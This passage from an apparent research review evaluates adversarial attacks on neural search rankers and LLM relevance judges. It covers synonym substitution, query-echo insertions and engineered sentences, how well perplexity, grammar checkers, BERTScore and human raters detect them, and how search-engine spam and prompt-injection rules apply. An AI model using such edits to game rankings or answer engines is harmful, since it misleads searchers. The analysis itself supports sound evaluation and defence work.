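| IDEM | 39.3 | 80.4 | 28 | 0.63 | 3.55 |
| Query-prepending control | 45.0 | 74.9 | 53 | 0.50 | 3.47 |
| PAT | 50.0 | 76.8 | 53 | 0.55 | 3.52 |
| Edited by GPT-4 | 53.4 | 87.0 | 16 | 0.64 | 3.72 |
| Brittle-BERT | 115.0 | 71.3 | 94 | 0.47 | 3.36 |
| PRADA | 126.2 | 51.7 | 69 | 0.42 | 3.33 |

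A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items and is 1 if they are identical. Bigdeli and colleagues do not report any, but their table has enough data to calculate them. A high imperceptibility score has a rank correlation of only about 0.40 with low perplexity, compared with 0.81 with Grammarly's quality score and 0.77 with a low share of flagged passages.

Two rows account for most of perplexity's weakness as a measure of imperceptibility. GPT-4's rewrites looked normal to readers more often than anything else in the test, yet their perplexity is the third highest, perhaps because of wordings like "pivotal nutrients", which are stilted and hard to predict but not wrong. The unedited passages have the lowest perplexity, yet readers suspected them half the time. Without these two rows, the correlation between low perplexity and imperceptibility is 0.89. Perplexity ranks attacks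 that splice new wording into old text reasonably well, but it fails to rank them against complete rewrites or unedited text.

The query shown beside each passage may have caused some of the false alarms in the unedited row, so the result there doesn't reflect only a weakness of perplexity. In Chen and colleagues' test, where unedited text scored better with readers, the rank correlation between low perplexity and imperceptibility is about 0.7. Grammarly's quality score also does better there, at 0.83. The main exception is the control, which ranks fourth of seven by perplexity but last with readers.

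All these correlations are rough because there are so few types of passage. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. This is too little evidence to conclude that grammar checkers are better than perplexity in general. A safer conclusion is that the choice of measure can change which method looks best, since among the edits EMPRA scores best by perplexity and GPT-4 scores best by grammar or acceptability.

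The measures correlate even more closely with the fluency ratings, at 0.48 for perplexity, 0.87 for the classifier and 0.93 for Grammarly. This is odd because the two annotators agreed about fluency barely more than chance would predict. Their averages may carry some information that individual ratings do not, but the ratings are so close together that a few different answers would change their order.

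Like the readers' scores, the classifier's results should be judged by comparing hits with false alarms. Bigdeli and colleagues emphasise that it missed more than 70% of EMPRA's passages, but it also flagged 22% of the originals. The percentages fit a sample of 32 passages of each kind, of which the classifier would have flagged nine by EMPRA and seven originals. That gives a d' of about 0.2, so the classifier could hardly tell the two groups apart. This supports the paper's claim better than the 70% miss rate does, although the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

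The classifier flagged 94% of Brittle-BERT's passages, which gives a d' of 2.3. The two annotators' d' was only 0.08 on the same type of passage, perhaps because they took some of the gibberish for copying damage. A bad score from a program therefore does not prove that people will suspect an edit.

A good score doesn't prove that readers will miss the edits, either. Liu and colleagues tested a version of PAT without the requirement that the added words fit the passage. Chegg Writing counted 57 issues in this version's passages and 59 in those of the full method, while Grammarly counted 104 and 98. (The paper describes these as averages, but 98 errors in a short passage is hardly possible, so they are presumably totals.) The two versions scored almost the same because the checkers could not measure whether the added words fit the passage. Readers, however, spotted the weakened version far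 more often, if its published score is right.

Grammarly also counted 132 issues in passages with the query in front, more than the 118 for PAT's version without any language requirements. Readers had ranked the two the other way, rating the queries much more fluent than PAT's additions. People type queries without capitals or full stops, which may be enough to explain the difference. Changing "when to prune apple trees" to "When to prune apple trees?" would presumably remove several issues without making the query fit the advertisement any better.

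### Language models as judges

A large language model could in principle assess how sentences fit together as well as how they are worded, because a researcher can give it a whole passage and ask whether anything looks out of place, and why. The automatic evaluations of IDEM, EMPRA and CRAFT do not include a judge of this kind, but at least one attack uses something similar while making its edits. Bigdeli and colleagues (2024) describe a framework that combines several existing attacks and uses "GPT-4 output fluency" as a reward, so it apparently favours edits that GPT-4 rates as fluent. If so, a high GPT-4 score afterwards would be weak evidence that the edits are natural, because the framework has already selected them for that score.

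The closest checks of whether such judges agree with people about edited passages cover properties other than fluency. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* compared GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, with three information retrieval experts on 30 documents from each of four attack methods. The model and the experts judged whether each document answered the query and whether the original and adversarial documents expressed the same information.

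On the first question, the judge answered "no" for every document. The experts answered "no" for all the documents from one method but for only 87–90% of those from the other three. On the second question, the judge was more lenient than the experts. For a method that replaces 30% of the tokens at random, the experts said that 92% of the documents no longer expressed the same information as the original, while the judge said so of 77%. The paper attributes the difference to repeated keywords, which seem to have led the judge to treat the texts as similar. This weakness is worrying because many search attacks add words from the query.

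The paper reports only overall percentages, which do not show whether the judge and the experts gave the same answers about the same documents. To show that a judge can replace human readers, a study would have to include unedited passages and report both the agreement on each passage and the judge's false-alarm rate.

Language models and people can agree closely when the task is clear. *CamoDocs* (2026) studies attacks on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from passages found by a search. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each answer was correct, and had three people recruited through Prolific check every answer in a sample. The model and the people agreed in 96.43% of cases on average. But the annotators were shown both the correct answer and the attacker's intended false answer, and there is no comparable answer key for judging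 whether a passage sounds natural.

The disagreement between readers also limits how well any judge can do. When two annotators give different answers about a passage, a judge that has to say "normal" or "manipulated" can match only one of them. In the EMPRA test, the annotators agreed on just 16 of Brittle-BERT's 32 passages. A judge that matched them on all 16 could match only one annotator on each of the others, so its agreement with the two annotators would average at most 75%. On IDEM's passages in the gentler setting, where Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed on 22 of 32, the maximum is 84%. No judge could therefore reach an agreement rate like the one in *CamoDocs* on these passages. A fairer standard is whether the judge agrees with readers as often as they agree with each other.

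Making an LLM judge more suspicious doesn't necessarily bring its judgments closer to those of human readers. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) inserted unrelated or hateful sentences into passages and found that GPT-4o, judging relevance, still gave many of the passages high scores. The researchers then told the judge to give the lowest score to passages with harmful content unrelated to the query, and to withhold the top score from passages with completely random content. Fewer attacks succeeded, though many still did, and the judge's scores moved further from human scores. The experiment tested relevance, but a judge of naturalness could have the same problem, since instructions that help it catch more edits may also make it reject clumsy passages that readers would accept.

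## Whether the edited passage keeps its meaning

A passage can still read smoothly after an edit and yet no longer say what its author wrote. Semantic preservation is the degree to which the edited version still says what the original said. In the attacker's formula, it appears as the condition that Sim(d, d′) must reach a minimum. In the EMPRA paper, Bigdeli and colleagues describe this as a minimum similarity in "core content". The condition covers three questions, which can have different answers:

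- Is the original content still there?
- Does that content still say the same thing?
- Does the passage now make a claim that the original did not make?

Changing "We are open all year" to "We are closed all year" in the orchard shop's advertisement keeps the sentence about opening times but reverses its meaning. Inserting a sentence about pruning leaves the original text intact but adds a claim, which may be wrong. A complete rewrite could omit the honey, misstate the opening times and add bad advice. The attacker mainly needs to preserve the original message, but the reader also has reason to worry about added claims, whether or not they answer the query.

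### How programs measure similarity

Wu and colleagues measured similarity with sentence embeddings. A trained model called an encoder turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and tends to give similar vectors to texts with similar subjects and wording. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Identical texts score 1. Wu and colleagues used a version of the Universal Sentence Encoder that first averages the word vectors, so changing one word in a long text has little effect on the text's vector. Opposites such as "open" and "closed" also occur in similar contexts, and encoders often give them similar vectors.

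In their 2026 paper on CRAFT, Bigdeli and colleagues used three other measures. BERTScore works token by token. A model such as BERT gives every token a vector that depends on the words around it, and the program pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text. Recall (R) is the average similarity for the tokens of the original, and precision (P) is the average for the tokens of the edited passage. The final score combines them:

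F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Lost content lowers R and added content lowers P, but neither depends on whether the content is true.

Token edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Every token counts equally, so adding "not" to a passage gives the same distance as adding "very", even though "not" can reverse the meaning.

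ROUGE-L recall uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

ROUGE-L recall = length of the shared sequence / length of the original

It measures how much of the original wording survives. Nothing that an editor adds can lower it.

The orchard advertisement has 14 words. The table gives the scores for four ways of editing it, counting each word as one token. The BERTScores are only illustrative, because they are based on assumed similarities of 0.8 for a replaced word, 0.5 for each added word and 1 for everything else.

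| Edit | BERTScore | Edit distance | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "open all year" becomes "open all season" | 0.99 | 1 | 0.93 |
| "open all year" becomes "closed all year" | 0.99 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Adds "Many owners of apple trees prune them in late winter." | 0.88 | 10 | 1 |
| Adds "Apple trees die if anyone prunes them in winter." | 0.89 | 9 | 1 |

The edit that reverses the opening times gets the same scores as the harmless one. The false sentence about pruning leaves recall at 1 and scores slightly better than the sensible sentence on the other two measures because it is one word shorter. Even adding "The shop has now closed for good" at the end would leave recall at 1, as would IDEM's real insertion about parents who use infant carriers "around age 3, 4, and 5".

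### A similarity score that barely varies

Bigdeli and colleagues applied their three measures to all the main methods. These are their results for passages from ranks 51–100, with the average number of tokens each method added.

| Method | BERTScore | Tokens added | Edit distance | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 0.9 | 0.1 | 13.1 | 0.9 |
| Brittle-BERT | 0.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 1.0 |
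| PAT | 0.9 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| IDEM | 0.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 1.0 |
| EMPRA | 0.9 | 29.8 | 29.8 | 1.0 |
| AttChain | 0.8 | 22.4 | 38.8 | 0.9 |
| CRAFT (Qwen) | 0.9 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 1.0 |
| CRAFT (Llama) | 0.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 1.0 |

BERTScore rounds to 0.9 for every method except AttChain. The tied methods include PRADA, which replaces words; Brittle-BERT, which adds gibberish; and EMPRA, which adds nearly 30 tokens to passages that average 58 words.

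The formula explains much of this, because most of the text is unchanged and that text dominates the average. If an editor adds 20 tokens to a passage of 58 and the original tokens keep a similarity of 1, the score is 0.93 when the added tokens have an average similarity of 0.5 to the passage. If their average similarity is only 0.3, the score is still 0.90.

A measure can rank methods only if the differences between them are larger than its rounding and sampling errors. A reported score of 0.9 can stand for anything from 0.85 to 0.95, so two tied methods could differ by almost 0.1. AttChain could also have scored 0.849 and a neighbour 0.851, which round to 0.8 and 0.9 even though they are almost equal. A second decimal place would help only a little. The paper gives two decimals for the inserted sentences from which CRAFT's training examples came, and the average for passages from ranks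 51–100 stays between 0.87 and 0.89 wherever the sentence is inserted. It's also unclear whether a reader would notice a difference of 0.01.

The counts of added tokens and edit distance are more informative. For methods that only insert text, the two are equal. PRADA adds almost nothing, so nearly all its edits are replacements. AttChain's edit distance exceeds its added tokens by about 16, so it also replaced or deleted about 16 tokens of the original. This supports the objection that AttChain can change the attacker's message, although the count doesn't show whether any of those tokens affected the meaning.

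BERTScore varies more for passages from the bottom of the ranking, where text inserted to match the query has less in common with the rest of the passage. It is 0.9 for PRADA, Brittle-BERT, PAT and IDEM, 0.8 for EMPRA and both versions of CRAFT, and 0.7 for AttChain. Taken at face value, these scores put CRAFT level with EMPRA and behind methods that insert gibberish. Bigdeli and colleagues nonetheless write that CRAFT avoids the loss of quality seen in EMPRA, on the grounds that it adds less text (about 19 tokens, compared with 33). But the length of an insertion is little evidence of whether the passage keeps its meaning.

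Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. For these bottom passages, the table gives PAT 11.2 added tokens and an edit distance of 6.3. Adding 11 tokens takes at least 11 edits, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong. For passages from ranks 51–100 on a set of test queries from 2020, the paper's text gives EMPRA a BERTScore of 0.8, but its table gives 0.9, the same as CRAFT.

Bigdeli and colleagues also argue that CRAFT preserves the core message because it leaves the original text unaltered. But an added sentence could still contradict that text or mislead the reader in some other way. When they built CRAFT's training data, they kept a sentence only if it did not lower the passage's rank, did not answer the query directly and was coherent enough, so a false sentence could pass.

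### PRADA's replacements in the eyes of readers

Wu and colleagues used both a program and people to check whether PRADA preserved meaning. On whole web documents, the edited versions were on average 95.2% similar to the originals. Three labellers rated each edited document's consistency with its original as 2 (completely consistent), 1 (partly consistent, with the original information still understandable) or 0 (unrelated). The average rating was 1.37, with a kappa of 0.41.

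The two figures are on different scales, and a cosine of 0.952 does not mean that 95.2% of the meaning survived. For the average rating to reach 1.37, at least 37% and at most about 68% of the ratings must have been 2. Raters therefore judged that some of the meaning had changed in roughly a third to two thirds of cases.

PRADA's 95.2% similarity is also less impressive when compared with random replacement in the same experiments. Wu and colleagues replaced the first 50 words of each document with random words, which changed 13.0% of the text, and similarity was still 90.9%. PRADA changed only 4.0% of the words and lost 4.8 points, compared with 9.1 for the random words, so it lost more similarity per changed word. The comparison is rough, since the first few changes may reduce similarity more than later ones and PRADA targets influential words. Still, it suggests that the high score is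 mostly due to the small number of changes and not to the quality of the synonyms.

The page about Japan's government shows what these changes look like. The published excerpt has 69 words, and PRADA changed eight of them:

| Original | Edited |
|---|---|
| today | currently |
| answered | answer |
| constitutional | constitution |
| it | he |
| useful | helpful |
| have | has |
| type | types |
| canada | canadian |

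The page rose from rank 60 to rank 35. Only "currently" and "helpful" are synonyms that fit the context. "Constitution monarchy" is ungrammatical, but a reader will still understand it as "constitutional monarchy". Readers will also understand the other wrong word forms.

The change to "he awards" is more serious. In the original, "it" refers to the constitution, which gives the vote to men and women aged 20 and over. "He" seems to refer to a person, and in a passage about a monarchy, a reader could easily take that person to be the monarch. The voting age and the type of government are unchanged, but the source of the right to vote is no longer clear. A labeller could reasonably rate such a passage 1.

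Counted in words, the excerpt has an edit distance of 8 and a ROUGE-L recall of 61/69, or 0.88. Both scores would have been the same if PRADA had changed "awards" to "denies" instead of changing "it", but the page would have said that Japan's constitution denies every adult the vote.

### How often the replacements are synonyms

*Elephant in the Room* (2020), which combined automatic measures with human judgements, found that most of the attacks it tested failed to preserve the original label properly. Early papers on text classifiers had claimed that replacing words with synonyms preserved meaning, as it should by definition. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced the Alzantot attack, reported that people found its edited texts similar to the originals. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) claimed in *Is BERT Really Robust?* that their attack, TextFooler, preserves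 semantic content.

Morris and colleagues retested TextFooler and the Alzantot attack by asking judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They objected to asking how "similar" two texts are, because two long texts that differ by a few words look similar even if those words change the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the Alzantot attack 2.70, both well below 4, the level for "agree". In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

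In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested individual word replacements. For each of four attacks, they showed crowdworkers 100 replaced words in a short stretch of the surrounding text, with the change highlighted. The workers rated their agreement that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 5 meant "somewhat agree". The study also included another 100 word pairs per attack, shown without context.

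| Attack | Average without context | Average in context | Rated above 5 in context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24 |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7 |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3 |

BAE did worst even though it accepts only edits with a sentence similarity of at least 0.936. BERT-Attack, a similar method, requires only 0.2. A high similarity score therefore does not guarantee that the meaning survives, although across all 400 replacements shown in context, those with higher similarity were more likely to satisfy the workers.

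Hauser and colleagues estimated from these ratings that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. Their standard was strict, counting an attack as valid only if every replacement in it was valid. If 24% of replacements are acceptable, about 6% of attacks with two replacements pass, and little more than 1% of those with three. But a text can contain several bad replacements and still make its main point. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, TextFooler's texts conveyed the reviewer's opinion almost as well as the originals. Preserving the main point may be enough for someone promoting an advertisement, but it wouldn't be enough for a passage about medicine doses.

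Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, explain why so many replacements fail. They first examined PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word, but does not distinguish between the senses when choosing one. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and "commend" is a synonym. "Urge" is a synonym only in another sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. Of the 26,600 words PWWS replaced in news texts, 20.2% became a synonym in the right sense, 75.4% a synonym in the wrong sense, and 3.8% merely changed form. This fits the workers' ratings of PWWS, which fell sharply once the workers saw the context.

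Other attacks choose from a list of words with similar vectors, or of words to which a language model assigns a high probability in that position. Chiang and Lee checked lists of 30 candidates against WordNet. TextFooler's list contained on average 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in a wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. The remaining 27 or so fit none of these categories. The two methods based on BERT did worse, and their lists occasionally included opposites. These counts cover candidates, not the replacements the attacks finally chose. The true share of usable candidates is probably higher, because WordNet will miss some acceptable replacements and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the unclassified words.

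Attacks rely on similarity thresholds to remove the bad candidates, but Chiang and Lee found these filters weak. They measured how well the similarity of word vectors separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It removed opposites almost perfectly (0.98), because the vectors they used had been adjusted to push opposites apart. For wrong-sense synonyms it managed only 0.63, and for other forms of the same word 0.43, which is worse than guessing. A stricter threshold therefore tends to favour "constitution" for "constitutional" over a real synonym. (A grammar checker might be expected to catch such errors, but it found fewer than a quarter of the verb forms that Chiang and Lee had deliberately made wrong.)

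Sentence embeddings were no better at telling synonyms from opposites. When Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words per text, similarity fell at nearly the same rate for both. Even when the replacements were random common words, similarity mostly stayed above 0.80, and many attacks accept edits that score above a threshold of about 0.85 or lower.

These results are relevant to PRADA, which finds synonyms with the same kind of adjusted word vectors as TextFooler and the same minimum similarity of 0.5. Morris and colleagues found that the minimum had to be 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences before people generally agreed that the meaning survived. With these limits and a grammar check, TextFooler's average rating rose to about 4, but its success rate on film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Wu and colleagues do not report results for PRADA with a stricter minimum, so it is unknown how many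 of its promotions depend on words like "he" and "constitution".

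## Relevance, and the line between manipulation and legitimate editing

An edit can keep a passage fluent and its meaning intact but still raise it above the rank its relevance justifies. Suppose the orchard shop adds "Many people wonder when to prune apple trees" to its advertisement. The sentence is grammatical, and the offer of cider and honey is unchanged. A neural ranking model may well move the passage up because it now contains the query, even though it does not say when to prune.

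### Relevance to a model and to a reader

People judge relevance by whether a passage helps with the question. A neural ranking model only predicts that judgement, so an editor can raise a passage's score without making the passage more useful to the reader. The same can happen when a large language model judges relevance, as in the earlier experiment where GPT-4o gave high scores to passages that contained unrelated sentences.

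Relevance also differs from quality. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), written for the people who rate its search results, define "Page Quality" as how well a page achieves its purpose and "Needs Met" as how well a result serves a particular search. A good advertisement for cider can have high Page Quality but not help someone who asked about pruning. Microsoft (2023) likewise listed relevance separately from quality and credibility in describing how Bing ranks pages. Most experiments on search attacks test only a relevance model, so the same edits might have less effect on a complete search engine.

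An added sentence is harder to classify when it is informative. If the shop adds "Prune apple trees in late winter, before the buds open", the passage correctly answers the query. The shop may care only about selling tools, but the searcher is better off with the new version than with the old one, so it is unclear why the edit should count as an attack.

Part of the difficulty is that a passage's rank depends on the other passages. Suppose the results for the pruning query are a full guide, a short article and the orchard advertisement, in that order, and their usefulness on a scale from 0 to 3 is 3, 2 and 0. Discounted cumulative gain, a common measure of a result list, divides each result's usefulness by log₂(rank + 1) and adds up the values, so lower results count for less. This list scores 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 0/2, or 4.26. The added sentence raises the advertisement's usefulness to 1. If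 the advertisement stays in third place, the list's score rises to 4.76. If the model moves it to first place, the score falls to 1/1 + 3/1.585 + 2/2, or 3.89. The list is then worse because the model overrated a real improvement to the passage, even though the shop did nothing to mislead anyone.

### Human judgements of pages edited for rank

Research on competitive search studies what happens when authors keep revising their documents in response to the rankings they see. In *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2020) built a program to make such revisions legitimately and had people judge the results. Goren and colleagues disapprove of developing manipulative methods, and argue that such work has no place in scientific publications even if it exposes weaknesses in ranking.

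Their program, which they call a bot, replaces one sentence of a document with a sentence from a document that ranks higher for the same query. (They copied sentences only to keep the experiment simple, since doing so on the real web would raise copyright problems.) The bot learned to choose replacements from two labels, each running from 0 to 4. The label r is the number of places the document gains in a list of five. The label c reflects how well the new sentence blends in. Some annotators saw both versions and tried to pick the original, others saw only the new version and tried to find the replaced sentence, and c is higher the more of them failed. The labels combine as a harmonic mean:

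l = 2rc / (r + c)

A replacement that gains four places but scores only 1 for blending in gets an overall score of 1.6, while one that gains two places and scores 2 for blending in gets 2. The bot therefore chooses a small gain in rank over a large one that fits the text poorly.

The larger of the two tests used short documents that students had written for an earlier ranking competition with 31 queries. The bot revised 113 documents that had ranked second to fifth, and Goren and colleagues compared its versions with the students' own revisions. Five annotators judged each document, which counted as relevant, or as high in quality, if at least three said so.

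| Version of the document | Average rank | High quality (%) | Relevant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.25 | 100.0 | 82.3 |
| Revised by its student author | 3.33 | 99.1 | 79.6 |
| Revised by the bot | 2.67 | 98.2 | 99.1 |

The percentages correspond to 93 relevant documents before the bot's revision and 112 after it, a statistically significant rise. The bot wasn't trained to improve relevance, but it took its new sentences from documents that ranked higher for the query, and many of these presumably addressed the query. Even a version trained for rank alone brought the relevant share to 98.2%. Optimizing only for rank can evidently make a document more useful, at least when the easiest way to rank higher is to borrow from better answers.

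These results have limits. The annotators judged relevance only as yes or no, so nobody knows whether the documents had become good enough for the ranks they reached. The ranking function used 25 conventional measures of a text's content rather than a neural model. The researchers had excluded low-quality documents, so quality could only fall, and it fell in two cases.

In a second test, the bot competed live against two students on each of 15 queries, with course-grade bonuses as the students' incentive. After one revision, the average rank of the bot's documents improved from 3.13 to 2.67, while that of the students' documents worsened from 3.20 to 3.40. Of the bot's 15 documents, 13 were relevant both before and after the revision, and the number of high quality fell from 15 to 14. The share of the students' documents that were relevant fell from 93% to 87%. But the quality of the bot's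 documents kept dropping in two further rounds, partly because nothing stopped it from inserting a sentence the document already contained.

Competition for rankings can also cause harm that isn't visible in any single edit. Goren and colleagues note that authors tend to imitate documents that have ranked well, and that even legitimate competition of this kind reduces the variety of topics in a collection.

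In *Datasets for Supervised Adversarial Attacks on Neural Rankers*, Khosrojerdi, Bigdeli and colleagues used a large language model to write sentences about the query's topic that do not answer the query, even by implication. They call this "indirect relevance" and regard it as what separates manipulation from a legitimate addition. Adding the best sentence for each passage moved 62.2% of passages from ranks 51–100 into the top ten. *Led to Mislead*, by Bigdeli and colleagues, similarly describes attackers as promoting a document without explicitly satisfying the query.

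If the sentences meet that requirement, these passages rose in the ranking without answering the query. Khosrojerdi and colleagues supply fluency and acceptability scores with each passage but no human judgement of relevance, so readers of the dataset have to trust that the sentences meet it. In the four human tests of search attacks described earlier, annotators judged suspicion, fluency or grammar and, in one test, meaning, but not whether the edited passage was more useful to the person searching.

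### Rewriting for AI answer engines

Authors have also begun to edit pages for AI answer engines, which write replies from web pages and cite some of them. Trying to get a page cited is called generative engine optimization (GEO). In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when many authors do this repeatedly. They mention earlier research in which adding statistics, quotations and citations made pages considerably more visible in generated answers. Such additions also help readers, provided they are genuine.

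The simulation covered six areas: retail, video games, books, general web questions, news and debate. Each had 20 queries with 5 to 10 documents per query. In every round, one language model ranked the documents, and a simple statistical model picked the five features, from a list of 25, that best distinguished the top 10%. The features included length, readability and the density of statistics. A second language model then tried to rewrite about 29% of the remaining documents to match the top group on those features, with instructions to preserve factual claims and invent nothing. Over 20 rounds, a document that never reached the top group went through five or six attempted rewrites on average. A third language model rated accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

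Gao and colleagues then calculated the correlation between a document's resemblance to the winners and its quality rating. The correlation was weak to begin with and fell in all six areas, by 0.018 to 0.107, with a mean of 0.068. In news it fell from 0.164 to 0.060, and in retail from 0.110 to 0.063. Average quality, however, hardly changed in several areas and rose in retail. The rewriting mostly did no harm to the documents themselves, but the features that helped documents rank well became a poorer guide to their quality.

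To check that rewriting alone was not the cause, the researchers repeated the process with randomly chosen target features. The correlation then fell by only 0.036 in news and did not fall in retail or debate. The debate comparison is weak because the correlation in that control run started at 0.009 and had little room to fall. The control is more convincing in news and retail, where the correlation started at 0.221 and 0.096.

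People checked the language model's quality ratings on a sample of documents. Their scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the model's, and the raters were fairly consistent with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). This agreement is enough to take the general direction of the results seriously, but probably not a change as small as 0.018.

The simulation also used ranking as a proxy for citation. When the ranking model wrote answers, a document it cited had outranked an uncited one about 85% of the time. Because the same model ranked the documents and wrote the answers, this figure may overstate how well ranking predicts citation in other answer engines.

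Another language model checked 3,472 of the rewrites and found invented information in 3.4% of them (about 118), even though the rewriting model had been told not to invent anything. This bears on legitimacy because an author who runs a page through a rewriting tool may publish a false claim without knowing it.

### What Google and Microsoft prohibit

In its spam policies, Google defines spam as techniques that "deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into featuring content prominently". The definition extends to attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in its search. Because of the "or", an edit can be spam even if it deceives no reader. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google also describes specific practices, and four of them come close to the edits in search attacks:

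- **Keyword stuffing** is filling a page with keywords, often in lists or out of context. A single natural sentence hardly fills a page. PRADA's comparison edit, which overwrote text with repeated query words, is a clear example of stuffing.
- **Hidden text** is text that visitors cannot easily see, such as white letters on a white background. An ordinary inserted sentence is visible.
- **Scaled content abuse** is producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. One advertisement would not qualify, but thousands of pages with machine-written insertions might.
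- **Hacked content** is anything that somebody places on a site without permission. A fluent and accurate sentence would fall under this rule if the editor had broken into another person's site to add it.

Google adds that it may act against practices it does not list. A shop that adds one fluent but empty sentence to its own page to rank higher therefore seems to meet the general definition of spam without matching any of the specific ones. To enforce the rule, Google would have to infer the shop's purpose from a sentence that looks like any other. Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* defines spam as techniques that imitate the signs of quality without delivering it, which fits this case better.

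Microsoft's rules now come closer to covering this kind of edit. According to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, Microsoft rewrote its rules for Bing in February 2026. The section on keyword stuffing is now called "Keyword Stuffing and Artificially Engineered Language" and also covers content designed to trigger citations or AI responses. A separate section prohibits prompt injection, planting text that interferes with the language models behind Bing and its assistant Copilot. A sentence about pruning gives a model no instructions, so only the rule on engineered language could apply to it.

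Yet Microsoft also encourages some similar edits. Its rewritten guidelines recommend stating facts directly and putting essential information near the top of the page. Attackers also favour the top of the page, because ranking models give it extra weight. An author following Microsoft's advice and one using IDEM's method could add a sentence in the same place, so a rule would have to distinguish the two edits by what the reader learns from the sentence.

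Google's instructions to raters show what the company regards as bad, but they do not prohibit anything. Google uses the ratings to measure how well its search works and to collect examples of helpful and unhelpful results, and it states that no single rating can move a page up or down. Raters first work out why a page exists, and may rate it "Lowest" if it was never meant to help people. The "Lowest" categories also include spammy pages and harmfully misleading information, while filler is one sign of a "Low" page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* reports that Google revised its guidance on both ratings in January 2025 to match its spam policies more closely.

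An empty sentence about pruning could count as filler, but one in an otherwise honest advertisement would probably not determine the rating. Raters in the Page Quality task also get a web address but no query, so they might not see why the sentence is there. In a Needs Met task, they would at least know what the searcher wanted.

### Four tests applied to four edits

An edit could count as illegitimate because of the author's intent, because it deceives readers, because it brings a higher rank without more usefulness, or because it breaks a search engine's published rules. These tests give different answers for the following edits, all aimed at the query "when to prune apple trees":

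- A gardening site changes the heading of an article on pruning from "Winter jobs" to "When to prune apple trees".
- The orchard shop adds "Many people wonder when to prune apple trees" to its advertisement.
- The shop instead adds "Prune apple trees in late winter, before the buds open."
- Somebody adds "The best time to prune apple trees is when they are in full blossom" to a genuine article about apple varieties.

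| Edit | Intent to gain rank? | Deceives the reader? | More rank without more usefulness? | Breaks published rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer heading | Often | No | No | No |
| Echo of the query | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Probably |
| True answer in an advertisement | Often | No | No | Probably not |
| False answer in an article | Not always | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

**Intent** is an unreliable test, though search engines rely on it heavily. In 2014 Bing prohibited keyword stuffing done with the "sole intent of artificially inflating the probability of ranking", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Updates Webmaster Guidelines* (2014). The gardening site may have changed its heading only to attract visitors, but the change still helps everyone who reads it. The bot in the competitions was designed only to produce smooth text that ranked well, yet its documents became more relevant.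 Conversely, someone who sincerely believes in pruning at blossom time does not intend to manipulate anything. Outsiders also usually cannot observe intent.

**Deception** explains what is wrong with the false answer, but much less of what is wrong with the echo. The echo makes no false claim, although a results page that showed only that sentence might lead searchers to expect an answer. It causes the model to misrank the passage, but only wastes some of the reader's time. PRADA's better synonyms would also pass this test, since replacing "today" with "currently" deceives nobody.

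The test of **a rank gain without a gain in usefulness** identifies both the echo and the false answer, as long as usefulness includes being correct. Annotators have to know the subject to apply it. The statement about blossom time is on topic and direct, so a person who knows nothing about fruit trees could easily mark it as relevant. The clearer heading adds very little to an article that already contained the answer, but it may raise the article's rank a good deal. That seems fair if the article had ranked too low before, so the test cannot require rank and usefulness to grow in proportion.

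**The published rules** have the advantage that authors can read them in advance. Microsoft even advises writing page titles that summarise the content in natural language suited to what people search for, as the gardening site did. But the rules differ between companies, change over time and do not closely reflect how useful a page is. Google lists copying content from other sites with only slight changes as an abusive practice, so the bot's borrowed sentences might have broken the rules on the real web while making the documents more relevant. A false answer is not automatically spam under Google's policies, unless, for example, it is part of a fraud or was added without permission, but it could lower a page's quality rating. Matt Southern of Search Engine Journal reported that an earlier edition of the instructions included pages that misinform users with "demonstrably inaccurate content"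 among those to be rated Lowest.

The papers differ on which edits are legitimate. Goren and colleagues call an edit legitimate if it maintains the document's quality. Khosrojerdi and colleagues call an insertion adversarial if it raises the rank and keeps the text fluent and coherent, but does not answer the query. A fluent sentence that adds no information and leaves the document's quality intact could therefore be legitimate under the first definition and adversarial under the second. Under the criterion of indirect relevance, the false answer does not count as manipulation because it addresses the query, although it is the most harmful of the four edits.

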